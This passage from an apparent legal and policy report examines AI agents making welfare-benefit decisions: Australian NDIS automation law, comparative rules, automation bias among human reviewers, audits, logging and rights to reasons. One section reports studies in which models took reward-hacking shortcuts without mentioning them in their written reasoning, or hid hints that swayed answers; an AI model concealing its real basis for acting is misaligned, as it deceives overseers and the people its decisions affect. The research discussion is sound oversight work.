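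The government justifies automation largely by the number of claims. The agency processes more than 660,000 a day, and according to the memorandum, handling them manually would be operationally impossible. The provisions that can be automated from the start concern claims, payments, maximum prices and the sorting of supports into groups. The government says it left out others, including those on age and residency, because it had not yet worked out how automation would operate. It also notes that existing rights to merits and judicial review continue.

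Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, and Sarah Sacher criticized the plan in an article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), where both work. They called the automation part a "Trojan horse" inside a bill about costs. They accept automation for simple decisions with one right answer, but argue that a discretionary decision has no such answer and needs a person who can consider how a disability affects someone's life.

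Their longer submission with Clare Brennan makes more specific objections. As far as they know, no Australian law had expressly authorised automated discretion before. The minister can add any other provision of the NDIS legislation to the list by legislative instrument, so in theory the whole scheme could be automated. If the added provision involves discretion, the minister need only be satisfied that adding it is "appropriate". Parliament can disallow the minister's instrument but not the chief executive's, which contains the actual rules. Only the chief executive can replace a program's decision, so someone harmed by an error approaches that office "as a supplicant" and cannot compel an answer. The submission proposed a general ban on automating discretion, except where the result clearly benefits the person.

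Parliament's changes weakened some of these objections more than others. Another objection was that the usual bar on reviewing one's own decision would block internal review of automated decisions, since the law treats them all as the chief executive's. The revised memorandum includes a provision that lifts the bar for such decisions, which answers much of this objection. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes a July amendment requiring the chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. That gives outsiders a brief chance to spot a bad rule.

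Accounts of the Senate's changes differ. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists no amendment on automation. Plan Partners' *NDIS Bill 2026 passes into law*, a notice from a company that manages participants' funding, lists human review of automated decisions as an addition. This may refer to review rights that the bill already preserved.

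The objection to the minister's power is the most serious and still stands, because a safeguard that depends on the minister finding automation "appropriate" is only as strong as the minister's judgement. The law also requires the chief executive to take all reasonable steps to ensure that a program does only what the chief executive could validly do, but failing to take those steps does not invalidate the program's action. The government chose this rule because it wanted certainty for thousands of daily payments. An action that was unlawful for another reason, as Robodebt's debts were, could still be challenged.

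The same Act also regulates acts much like steps 6 and 7. The agency may suspend the plan of someone who does not respond, but only after at least five attempts to reach them by their preferred means, with three to four months between the first and the last. Attempts made while the person is in hospital or homeless do not count. Before recovering a debt, the agency must explain to the participant why the debt exists, allow 28 days for a response, and give reasons if it goes ahead. Neither suspension nor debt recovery is among the provisions that can be automated from the start, but the minister could add them.

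The benefits agent, which sends one letter and then stops payments, would fail these requirements no matter who made the decision. A legislature can evidently remove much of the discretion from a suspension by spelling out what an agency must do first. A computer can then check most of the conditions, but whether the recipient is in hospital is harder to check because the agency may have no record of it.

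For the two steps, the various limits produce roughly these results:

| Law | What a computer may decide alone | Step 6: suspension | Step 7: debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, general rule | Acts that a legal provision allows, with no discretion or margin of assessment | No, if the agency "may" suspend | Possible if the law fixes the result |
| Germany, social benefits | Cases with no reason for an official to step in | Doubtful once the recipient offers an explanation | Possible in a routine case |
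| France | Cases decided under criteria set in advance | Possible if the agency has defined the acceptable excuses | Possible if it can explain the estimate |
| Finland | Matters that need no case-by-case consideration, or where an official has already given it | Only under a fixed rule, or after an official has assessed the excuse | Possible after an official has settled any disputed income |
| Australia, social security | Any decision under the Secretary's arrangement | Yes, but the usual duties apply | Yes, with proper evidence |
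| Australia, NDIS | Provisions on the list, with fixed answers for any discretion | Not yet on the list | Not yet on the list |

In France, Germany and Finland, Article 22 of the GDPR applies as well.

### Can existing doctrine cope?

Some scholars think this requires little new law. The best-known version of the argument is *Regulating by Robot* (2017), by the law professor Cary Coglianese and David Lehr. They concluded that US agencies could use machine learning comfortably within existing doctrine, even to make some decisions without a person.

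Their argument on delegation starts from the leniency of American constitutional law, which lets Congress hand over broad powers if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide their use. They argued that a machine-learning system easily meets that standard because it cannot run until somebody has defined mathematically what it should optimise. Courts are most suspicious of delegation to private parties because they may pursue their own interests, which an algorithm does not have. Agencies also routinely rely on measuring instruments without anyone calling it delegation. People still choose the system's objective and data, and can stop it.

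Coglianese and Lehr's point about objectives suits the systems they wrote about, which predict or classify. If an agency trains a model to predict overpayments, it has to specify what counts as an overpayment and how bad each kind of error is. But officials give an agent its goal in ordinary words, and an instruction such as "Find and correct overpayments" doesn't specify how to weigh money recovered against the risk of cutting off someone entitled to benefits. A supplier also trained the agent's language model for general use, so nobody at the agency defined what it optimises. The written goal might still be an intelligible principle, since American courts accept very vague ones, but it no longer shows that officials made the important choices.

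The comparison with measuring instruments also fails, because a thermometer supplies a fact for an official to use, while the benefits agent decides which facts to collect, assesses them and then stops the payments.

Sales makes a more modest claim for English law. He expects judicial review to fill gaps where there is no comprehensive statute on AI, as in the UK, and believes that court rulings also guide what officials do next. He relies on two Court of Appeal cases from 2020. *Johnson* concerned Universal Credit rules designed with automation in mind. If a payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday and the employer paid on a different day, the rules could count two salaries in one month, which sharply reduced the claimants' benefit for that month. The government argued that this was necessary for a simple automated calculation covering millions of people, but the court held that it was irrational.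 In *Bridges*, the court found that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

*Johnson* would help a recipient whose income the agent had estimated by a method that produced absurd results. *Bridges* may be more useful against agents, because the court was concerned with privacy and an agent that searches tax records also interferes with it. If the law must limit a police officer's choice of whom to put on a watchlist, it would be strange to let an agent choose whose records to open with no limits except a general goal.

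In one case, though, the court could examine written regulations, and in the other, police policies. Nobody wrote down the agent's 14-day practice. A court could strike it down, but a recipient would first have to discover it, and her own file would show only a suspension after 14 days.

A more basic problem for the law on discretion is how to tell whether an agent has properly considered a case. Australian judges require a decision-maker to give genuine consideration to what the person has put forward, and sometimes describe this as an "active intellectual process". In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration* (2017), the Full Federal Court set aside two visa cancellations because the minister had spent at most 43 minutes on both files, too little to have considered them properly. Time spent is not useful evidence for an agent, which can read a long file in seconds.

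A workable middle course would be for a court to test what the agent did with the information. The agency could run the recipient's case again without the sentence about the hospital, several times if necessary, and see whether the result changes. If it never does, the agent gave her explanation no weight. This test avoids the problems with two stricter positions. Requiring a human intellect would invalidate every discretionary decision by a program, so a deeming provision that covers discretion would achieve nothing. Accepting the deeming provision as sufficient would make the duty to consider meaningless, because the Secretary would count as having considered letters that no person read. The test would be a fair adaptation of existing doctrine, somewhat in the spirit of Kerr's dissent, but it requires the agency to have kept the same model and inputs.

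Agencies can also make the doctrine easier to satisfy by using separate software to block any suspension until fixed conditions are met, such as a 28-day wait and two attempts at contact. The agent could still choose freely which records to fetch and what to ask. An official would have approved the conditions, so any suspension would follow a rule that someone with authority had adopted. Someone would still need to be responsible for the income estimate, because the conditions would not reveal that the agent had matched the wrong tax record.

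An officer would solve the problem of authority more completely by reading the file and deciding to adopt the agent's proposal. Under *Carltona* the decision would be the minister's, and under *Pintarich* there would be a mental process behind it. But this works only if the officer reaches her own conclusion. The officer in *Pintarich* entered the details himself, yet the letter that was sent contained a promise he had never decided to make.

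## Can human reviewers oversee an agent's many steps?

People can check a few of an agent's steps well, but not every step when the agent handles thousands of cases. Experiments show that experienced caseworkers often accept a computer's wrong answer to a question they could have answered correctly alone. An agency that relies on human review therefore has to choose carefully which steps people check, and then find out whether the reviewers catch mistakes.

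### What the rules expect of a reviewer

The legal tests for human involvement vary, but they assume roughly the same kind of reviewer, one who has the authority to change the result, knows the subject, sees the information she needs and has time to consider it. Drawing on a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a reviewer also needs "fitting intentions", meaning that she wants to prevent harm to the people affected.

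In practice, a reviewer must be willing to disagree with the computer, and sometimes with her manager. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used software to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override the software, but they had heavy workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. The EDPS says that under Robodebt, targets for the number of debt notices led many employees to process them without proper review.

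The EU's Joint Research Centre found a similar problem in experiments with 1,400 professionals making hiring and lending decisions. Participants were no more likely to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests above fairness. A benefits officer whose manager tracks how much money she recovers has a similar reason to approve debts.

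Few legal rules cover such working conditions. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both EU laws neglect the quality of human oversight. The AI Act requires reviewers to have competence, training and authority, for instance, but does not limit how many cases they handle in an hour. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) covers more of the practical details, including whether reviewers can pause the whole system without fear of reprisal and whether they have a maximum workload for each shift. The checklist is a self-assessment tool, so an institution that fails an item has not necessarily broken the law.

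### Four minutes per case

Suppose the benefits agent takes 10,000 cases through all eight steps, for a total of 80,000 steps. Checking each step for 30 seconds would take about 667 hours, or 18 weeks for one full-time reviewer. A large agency could staff that. But 30 seconds is only enough for simple checks, such as whether a letter went to the address on file. A reviewer would need far longer to compare an income estimate with payslips.

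The same 667 hours come to four minutes per case, which the agency could divide up in other ways:

| Form of oversight | How reviewers spend the time | What they are likely to catch | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each step | 30 seconds on each of eight steps | Obvious slips, such as a wrong address | Anything that needs a second document |
| Approve the final outcome | Four minutes on the debt | A debt that does not fit the rest of the file | A wrongful suspension, until the money has already stopped |
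| Approve selected steps | Two minutes on the record match, two on the suspension | A stranger's tax record, or a good excuse for not replying | Mistakes in the estimate or the debt |
| Monitor, with power to stop | No set time on any case; staff watch totals and alerts | A sudden jump in suspensions | A single wrong debt |

The first three forms put a human in the loop, and the last puts one on the loop.

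Approving every step has another problem besides haste. If the agent matches someone to the wrong tax record at step 3, it can still do every later step correctly, so a reviewer who compares each step only with the one before can catch the error only at step 3. Approving only the debt lets one person see the whole case, but the agent compiled the file she reads, and a file built around the wrong tax record can look consistent.

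Monitoring takes less work than these checks but cannot replace them. If the agent finished all 10,000 cases in a 40-hour week, it would take 2,000 steps an hour, or more than one every two seconds. In a 1983 paper that the EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an "impossible task". She argued that an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working. The operator cannot follow the system's reasoning in real time, and so can judge only whether its decisions look broadly acceptable.

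Watching totals is still worthwhile. If suspensions jump from 60 a day to 400, someone should stop the agent and find out why. But watching totals doesn't help a recipient whose wrongful suspension is one of the usual 60.

Reviewers' time seems best spent approving selected steps, with monitoring in the background. Official advice in Canada and Australia concentrates on actions that are risky or hard to reverse, which clearly include the suspension. The record match also seems worth reviewing. It does no immediate harm, but a mistake there is among the most damaging and is quite easy for a person to spot early.

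### How many errors are there to find?

If each step is 99% accurate and errors are independent, about 7.7% of cases, or 773 of the 10,000, contain at least one error.

The 7.7% figure assumes that errors in the same case are independent, which is unlikely. With 99% accuracy at each of the eight steps, the share of faulty cases could range from 1%, if all eight steps always failed together, to 8%, if no case ever had more than one error, so 7.7% is near the top of the range. If errors clustered, reviewers would have fewer faulty cases to find, but each would contain more errors on average.

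Errors can also repeat across cases. If the agent misreads one large employer's payroll data, it may get the wrong income for everyone who works there. A reviewer who sees one such case may correct it and move on, whereas someone who compares 20 would see the pattern. At least some reviewers therefore need to compare cases.

Later steps can correct earlier ones. Under the same assumptions, at least one of steps 1 to 4 goes wrong in about 3.9% of cases, and the letter at step 5 gives the recipient a chance to object. If replies led the agent to fix half of those cases, the share with an uncorrected error would fall from 7.7% to 5.8%. But this relies on the recipient to do the checking, as Robodebt did, and does not help anyone who never receives the letter.

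The benefit of reviewers depends on how many errors they catch. If they checked every step, catching 70% of the errors would reduce the share of faulty cases to 2.4%, while catching 20% would reduce it only to 6.2%. Reviewers would also add errors. The agent makes about 800 errors in 80,000 steps, and reviewers who wrongly changed 1% of its correct steps would add 792 more.

### What happens when people review a computer's advice

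Automation bias, first studied in aviation and medicine, is the tendency to defer to a computer even when other evidence contradicts it. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three Dutch experiments that tested for it. Participants acted as members of a school board and chose which of three new teachers would lose her job. Each teacher had a written assessment from a personnel officer and a score for her future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to choose which evidence to believe. Some participants were told that the score came from an algorithm, and others that it came from human consultants.

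In the first study, of 605 members of the public, 11.5% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from an algorithm, and 11.9% did when it came from consultants. The second study, of 904 people, also found no significant difference between sources. However, its participants of Dutch descent were more likely to act on a low score if the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding surname (12.3% against 8.6%), regardless of the score's source.

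The third study tested 1,345 civil servants in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority used a discriminatory algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims. The civil servants were less likely to follow the algorithm than the consultants, and they were not harsher on the teacher with the Moroccan-sounding name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, an effect that might fade.

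These results are encouraging, but the participants had the evidence against the score right beside it, in a colleague's words. An agent's reviewer may not have that advantage.

Reviewers without such evidence seem to do worse. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits who help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group had no help, and the other 94 caseworkers saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers planted wrong suggestions to vary the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

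Caseworkers scored 49% on average without suggestions and 27 percentage points more with a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate. On the 35 questions for which some participants saw a wrong suggestion, the control group got 38% right. A correct suggestion raised this to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it by 18 points, to about 20%. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, cutting accuracy by about two-thirds.

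The caseworkers also could not judge how accurate their chatbot was, and their estimates had almost no correlation (0.04) with its real accuracy. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still scored only 65%, because they rejected many of its correct suggestions.

Better AI models do not make these findings out of date, because the researchers set the accuracy. However, the caseworkers advise applicants rather than decide claims, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. An official who could consult the rule book might do better if she had time. Even without looking anything up, the caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question, longer than the 30 seconds per step in the benefits example.

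In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to review student work with a deliberately wrong mark, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI system. Experts were more likely to let an unfairly harsh mark stand if they thought it came from AI, Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. This seems to conflict with the Dutch results. One possible reason is that the Dutch participants could read a contradictory assessment, while the education experts had to find the error themselves by marking the work. If benefits officers behave like the education experts, they may miss the errors that cost recipients money.

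A person reviewing an agent's work may also count the same evidence twice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, although extra information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. Similarly, an officer who reads an agent's summary of a file and then its recommendation may think she has two reasons to approve the debt, when both rest on the same tax record.

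Two studies looked at officials who handle real claimants. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave eight unemployment insurance adjudicators in Colorado a tool that drafts questions for claimants and employers, much as the benefits agent does at step 5. The adjudicators alternated between weeks with and without the tool and wrote 788 drafts for past claims. All eight found it useful. But quality reviewers who did not know which drafts were written with the tool saw no clear improvement, and it saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could be due to chance. The tool ran on a small open model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of what AI can do in late 2026. The study does show that staff can find a tool useful even when it makes no measurable difference to their work.

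In the other study, *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave caseworkers in public employment agencies predictions of how long jobseekers would be out of work. The aim was to direct more help to those at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers changed how they spent their effort, but not in the intended way. An agency therefore cannot assume that officials will use a computer's output as its designers expected.

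All these experiments tested people on separate pieces of advice. Reviewing an agent is probably harder, because the agent also chooses which records to fetch and so helps determine what the reviewer sees.

### Does human oversight make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green thinks many governments have relied on human oversight without checking whether it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that an official can override the algorithm, and others try to make the official's involvement meaningful.

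Green argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies require. As a result, Green says, the policies can legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer any objection by pointing to the person in charge. If the benefits agency knew that its income estimates were unreliable, it could launch the agent anyway and promise that officers would approve each debt. When an officer approved a wrong debt, the agency and its supplier could blame that officer.

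Green would therefore move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then have a say, through a democratic process, in whether the agency could go ahead.

The EDPS accepts much of this criticism. It agrees that merely adding a person is unlikely to prevent harm, and that oversight does not excuse a defective system. Its 2026 checklist says an agency should not deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly. But the EDPS thinks oversight can reduce harm if the organisation gives reviewers proper training, time and authority. When something goes wrong, it wants an investigation of the underlying causes, such as a badly designed screen or too many alerts, before anyone blames the reviewer.

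The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. The EDPS also discusses legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", under which organisations would justify their systems, rotate reviewers and publish tests of how well oversight works. Green asks for much the same evidence, but wants it before the agency may use the system.

People do sometimes catch a computer's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied a US child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had caused the software to show staff some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones. They also had other information about the families, which fits the pattern in the experiments, where reviewers do better when they have information that did not come from the computer.

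People can also intervene before the system produces any output to review. Digital Government Hub's *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on AI in American benefits programmes, calls for adequately resourced human decision-making from design through deployment. This partly answers Green, because someone involved in the design can still say the agency should not build the system.

One legal argument for human review is that an officer who actually makes the decision can supply authority that an agent lacks, but this doesn't show that she will catch errors.

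Green's alternative depends on institutions, which can also fail, as when Robodebt went ahead despite internal legal advice. His proposal would have been harder to ignore than that advice, because the department would have had to defend the method in public. Green seems right that the agency should bear the burden of proof. Before counting the reviewer as a safeguard, it should show that she catches a reasonable share of errors in cases like the ones she will handle.

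### Which remedies have evidence?

**Checkpoints at irreversible steps** have a strong logical case, because a review before a suspension can prevent harm that a later review can only compensate for. None of the experiments above tested whether reviewers catch more errors with fewer checkpoints. The Los Angeles results suggest that a checkpoint is only useful if the reviewer has her own source of evidence. At step 6, she could phone the recipient or look for an earlier letter about a hospital stay.

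**Random audits** have the firmest basis, though only for measuring errors. Benefits agencies already use them for human decisions. State and federal teams in the US check a random sample of unemployment insurance decisions every quarter, according to Magesh and colleagues. If 7.7% of the benefits agent's cases were faulty, a random sample of 500 would normally estimate that rate to within about 2.3 percentage points, provided the auditors could recognise an error. To do so, they would need payslips or other evidence from outside the agent's file.

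Reviewing such a sample does little for people whose cases are not in it. The sample would include only about 39 of the 773 faulty cases, and the EDPS notes that the harm may already have happened by the time of the review. The sample can also miss rare faults entirely. If an error affected 20 people in 10,000, a sample of 500 would have a 36% chance of including none of them. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system is uncertain, and making sure the sample covers different groups of people.

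**Seeded test cases** are errors that managers deliberately plant among the real work. In airport security, software occasionally adds a fictional weapon to an X-ray image, and the screener then learns whether she spotted it. The Los Angeles and education experiments also planted errors, so the method can measure how well people review. If the benefits agency planted 50 wrong record matches and officers caught 35, it could estimate their catch rate at 70%, give or take 13 points.

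It is less certain that seeding makes reviewers more alert. The EDPS says it does, but gives no figures. It also cites research showing that people defer less to automation if they see it fail during training, which makes the claim plausible. The agency would have to plant the errors in copies of files, so that no real person received a letter about an invented debt.

**Limits on volume** have indirect support. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites studies suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase overreliance on computers. In the Colorado trial, adjudicators worked without a backlog. Quality reviewers preferred the drafts these adjudicators wrote without AI to the versions the agency had originally sent in 56% of comparisons, and preferred the originals in 26%. The extra time may have helped, but the participants may also have been unusually skilled, or more careful because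 researchers were watching.

A limit on reviewers' workload works only if it also slows the agent. An officer who spends five minutes on each file, six hours a day, can review 72 files a day. At that rate, one officer would need 139 working days to review 10,000 cases, while an agent might propose all the debts within a week. The agency would have to cap the agent's daily proposals at the number its officers can review. Otherwise the backlog would put the officers back under time pressure.

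Override rates are easy to publish but also easy to misread. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. A high rate of agreement does not prove that officers defer to the system, and a lower rate is not necessarily better. The Los Angeles caseworkers said they followed about 70% of their chatbot's suggestions, and an override rate of around 30% would have looked like independent judgment. But how often they followed the suggestions did not depend significantly on the chatbot's accuracy, so they could not tell good advice from bad.

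Publishing the rate could also encourage managers to set a target for it, which officers could meet by changing correct decisions. The agency could learn more from two figures taken from audits and seeded cases: the share of the agent's errors that officers catch, and the share of its correct steps that they wrongly change. An officer who approves everything would score zero on both, and one who overrides at random would score about the same on both.

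## How can a person find out what an agent did and have it corrected?

People can often get reasons for an automated decision, but the reasons help only if someone can change the result. Since November 2025, the officials who assess older people for home care in Australia have been unable to do this, because the law requires them to accept an algorithm's result. Even where an official can cancel a wrong decision, doing so may not repair the harm it has already caused.

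### Reasons and the record behind them

Under Australia's federal judicial review statute, a person who can challenge a decision can usually also demand a written statement of reasons. The statement must set out the findings on important questions of fact, refer to the evidence for them and explain the decision. Germany also requires reasons for written decisions, but an authority can omit them if it uses automatic equipment and the circumstances don't call for reasons. That exception suits routine printouts, but it should not cover an agent that stops someone's income because they didn't answer a letter.

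The software around an agent has to record what the agent does during the run, because the agency will have no other record of it later. An officer can reread the file and try to remember what she was thinking when she made a decision, but a model has no memory of the run. If staff ask the same model a month later why it suspended a payment, it will write a plausible answer based on the file.

Suppose the recipient in the benefits example moved house in January and gave the agency her new address. A short record of step 6, the suspension, might look like this:

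| What the record must hold | Sample entry, 3 March |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Version 12: "Suspend payment if no reply arrives within 28 days of the letter." The Director of Payment Integrity approved it on 10 January |
| Model version | Supplier's release of 4 December, with the agency's settings file 31 |
| Data read | Letter of 2 February; incoming mail, no reply found; two addresses: 14 Hill Street (agent's long-term memory, last June) and 3 Mill Lane (payment system, 20 January) |
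| Tools used | Mail search at 02:14:07; "suspend" command in the payment system at 02:14:09 |
| Approvals | None; no officer opened the file |
| Effects | Stopped the A$800 payment due on 5 March; sent a notice to 14 Hill Street |

The statement of reasons for the same step could be much shorter:

> We suspended your payment on 3 March. On 2 February we wrote to you at 14 Hill Street because your employer reported more income than you declared. We asked you to reply by 2 March and found no reply. The law allows us to suspend a payment when someone does not answer such a letter. An AI agent made this decision, and no officer looked at your case first. If you had replied by 2 March, we would have kept paying you while we considered your answer. We have not decided that you owe us money. If you did not get our letter, or had a good reason for not replying, you can call us and an officer can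 restore your payment.

The recipient can see the mistake in the second sentence without reading the log. A template that said only "you did not respond to our request" would have hidden it. An investigator also needs the log, because it shows that the agent had the right address but used a different one from its memory. The same error may have affected other people.

The statement also exposes a legal weakness, because suspending a payment involves discretion and nothing in the statement suggests that anyone exercised it. An agency may be tempted to add that it weighed all the circumstances, but a court with a complete log could check whether that was true.

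### The right to an explanation in the EU

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision about them. The leading judgment on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk.

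CK won a final ruling in 2019 that the company had not explained the assessment properly. It had told her little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". But the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that she already had enough information, so she went back to court. The judge there noticed that, according to the information CK had received, her credit standing was very good, although the actual assessment had lost her the contract. The explanation may therefore have described a different calculation from the one used in that assessment.

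The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must let the person tell which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company can't avoid the duty because its system is complicated. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

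A benefits agency therefore couldn't meet this duty by sending the recipient its log, which for a real run might list hundreds of database queries. The sample statement comes closer, and its sentence about what would have happened if she had replied is the kind of comparison the Court had in mind. That comparison is easy to make for a fixed rule, but for an agent the agency would have to rerun the case more than once with one fact changed, because a language model's answers can vary.

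An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, the value of each factor in her case, and a year of scores calculated by the same rule so that she could check hers. The CJEU did not require all of that. It pointed out that a separate part of the GDPR lets people obtain the data itself and check that it is correct. With an agent, this may be the more useful right, since many of its worst errors will come from wrong data. A recipient who saw the tax record behind her debt could recognise at once that it named an employer she had never worked for.

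But that record would contain a stranger's personal data. Suppliers may also claim that parts of an agent are trade secrets. The CJEU held that in either case the organisation must give the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that the GDPR does not permit a rule like Austria's, which generally refused access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

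All this applies to solely automated decisions, but Article 86 of the AI Act covers some cases where an official is involved. Someone significantly affected by a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system can ask the organisation using it to explain "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and the main elements of the decision. If an officer had approved the debt at step 7, the recipient could still ask how the agent contributed. She probably can't use this right until December 2027, when the rules that make a benefits system high-risk start to apply. The right also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides it, so for a solely automated debt she would rely on the GDPR.

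### Can the model's written reasoning serve as the reasons?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and the text often reads like an official's notes. Australia's DTA suggests that agencies capture it, for instance by prompting the model to "think step-by-step". However, the reasoning a model writes down is not always what produced its answer, so an agency that edits this text and sends it to the recipient may give them the wrong explanation.

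*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example from Google in which a training penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts here are ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. In a similar run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

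Google caught the mistake in this small run, which played no part in any released model. But a benefits agency would not normally know whether its supplier had made the same mistake. About one shortcut in nine went unmentioned even before the penalty had any effect.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old by late 2026 standards, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. An agency could still use the method by adding an irrelevant fact to copies of its own files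 and, where the agent's decision changes, checking whether its reasoning mentions the fact.

People also give reasons that don't match their real motives, and courts accept officials' written reasons every day. But an official puts her name to her reasons, and in some proceedings a lawyer can question her about them. She also accepts that they justify the decision, whatever first prompted it. A contributor to the Australian Public Law blog argues that in many cases a human should have to state the reasons for an automated decision and respond to the applicant's arguments. That seems right for an agent's decision whenever the recipient disputes the facts or the decision involved discretion. The official giving the reasons could take the facts from the log and test the explanation by rerunning the case. If she couldn't find a reason she was prepared to defend, she should cancel the decision.

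The written reasoning is still worth keeping because it can give investigators a lead. If the model wrote that the recipient "probably moved to avoid contact", the agency has found a serious problem, whether or not that reasoning affected the result. But the text may not be suitable to send out unedited. The DTA warns that explanations drawn from an agent's reasoning should not expose personal or sensitive data, and suggests a separate, auditable record of the decision if there is a risk that they would.

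### Which steps can the recipient challenge?

The *Bond* case, which set Australia's test of a "final or operative" decision, also shows how a damaging finding can fall outside review. The broadcasting tribunal had found that the businessman Alan Bond was not a fit and proper person, and therefore that companies he controlled were not fit to hold broadcasting licences. The High Court held that the finding about the companies was a reviewable decision, because the statute required that finding, but that the finding about Bond himself was not, because it was only a step in the reasoning.

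The income estimate at step 4 resembles the finding about Bond. It may determine every later step, but a court would not normally review it on its own unless the statute required a separate ruling on income. In a later case, *Griffith University v Tang* (2005), the High Court added that a decision must itself affect legal rights or obligations. It is therefore doubtful that a court could review step 8, because the amount the recipient owes does not change when the agency refers her debt to a collector.

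The United Kingdom has no equivalent statutory threshold. Its procedural rules allow judicial review of "a decision, action or failure to act" in the exercise of a public function, although a court may refuse a claim that comes too early or where the person could appeal instead. Leaving aside the doubts about whether a computer can decide anything, the steps probably compare like this:

| Step | Australia: a decision under *Bond*? | UK: likely route |
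|---|---|---|
| 2. Fetches tax records | No | Data protection complaint; judicial review if the agency had no power to obtain them |
| 3. Matches the records | No, but she can attack the match when she challenges the debt | Request to correct the data, or an appeal against the later decision |
| 4. Estimates income | Usually not | Appeal against the decision that uses the estimate |
| 5. Writes to the recipient | Probably not, though an unfair deadline may be reviewable conduct | Judicial review of an unfair procedure, if the court does not consider it premature |
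| 6. Suspends payment | Yes, because it takes effect at once | Judicial review, as there is ordinarily no appeal |
| 7. Raises a debt | Yes | Usually an appeal to a tribunal, after asking the department to reconsider |
| 8. Refers the debt | Doubtful | Judicial review or a complaint |

Despite the "no" entries, the recipient can still raise an error at step 2, 3 or 4 when she challenges step 7, because such an error can make the debt unlawful. But she can't ask a court to correct the match before it does any harm, and if the agency never raises a debt, the wrong record may stay in her file indefinitely.

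At step 6, the British rules are less convenient for the recipient than the Australian ones. In Britain, she can challenge a debt at a tribunal without paying a fee, but she may have to go to the High Court to challenge the suspension that is stopping her from paying rent. In Australia, she can ask for an internal review of a suspension and then go to the federal review tribunal, which can substitute its own decision. The Secretary can also keep paying her during a review, which may help her more than winning six months later.

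Delays are likely to get worse. Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI has "drastically increased" the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.

### Australia's aged-care tool

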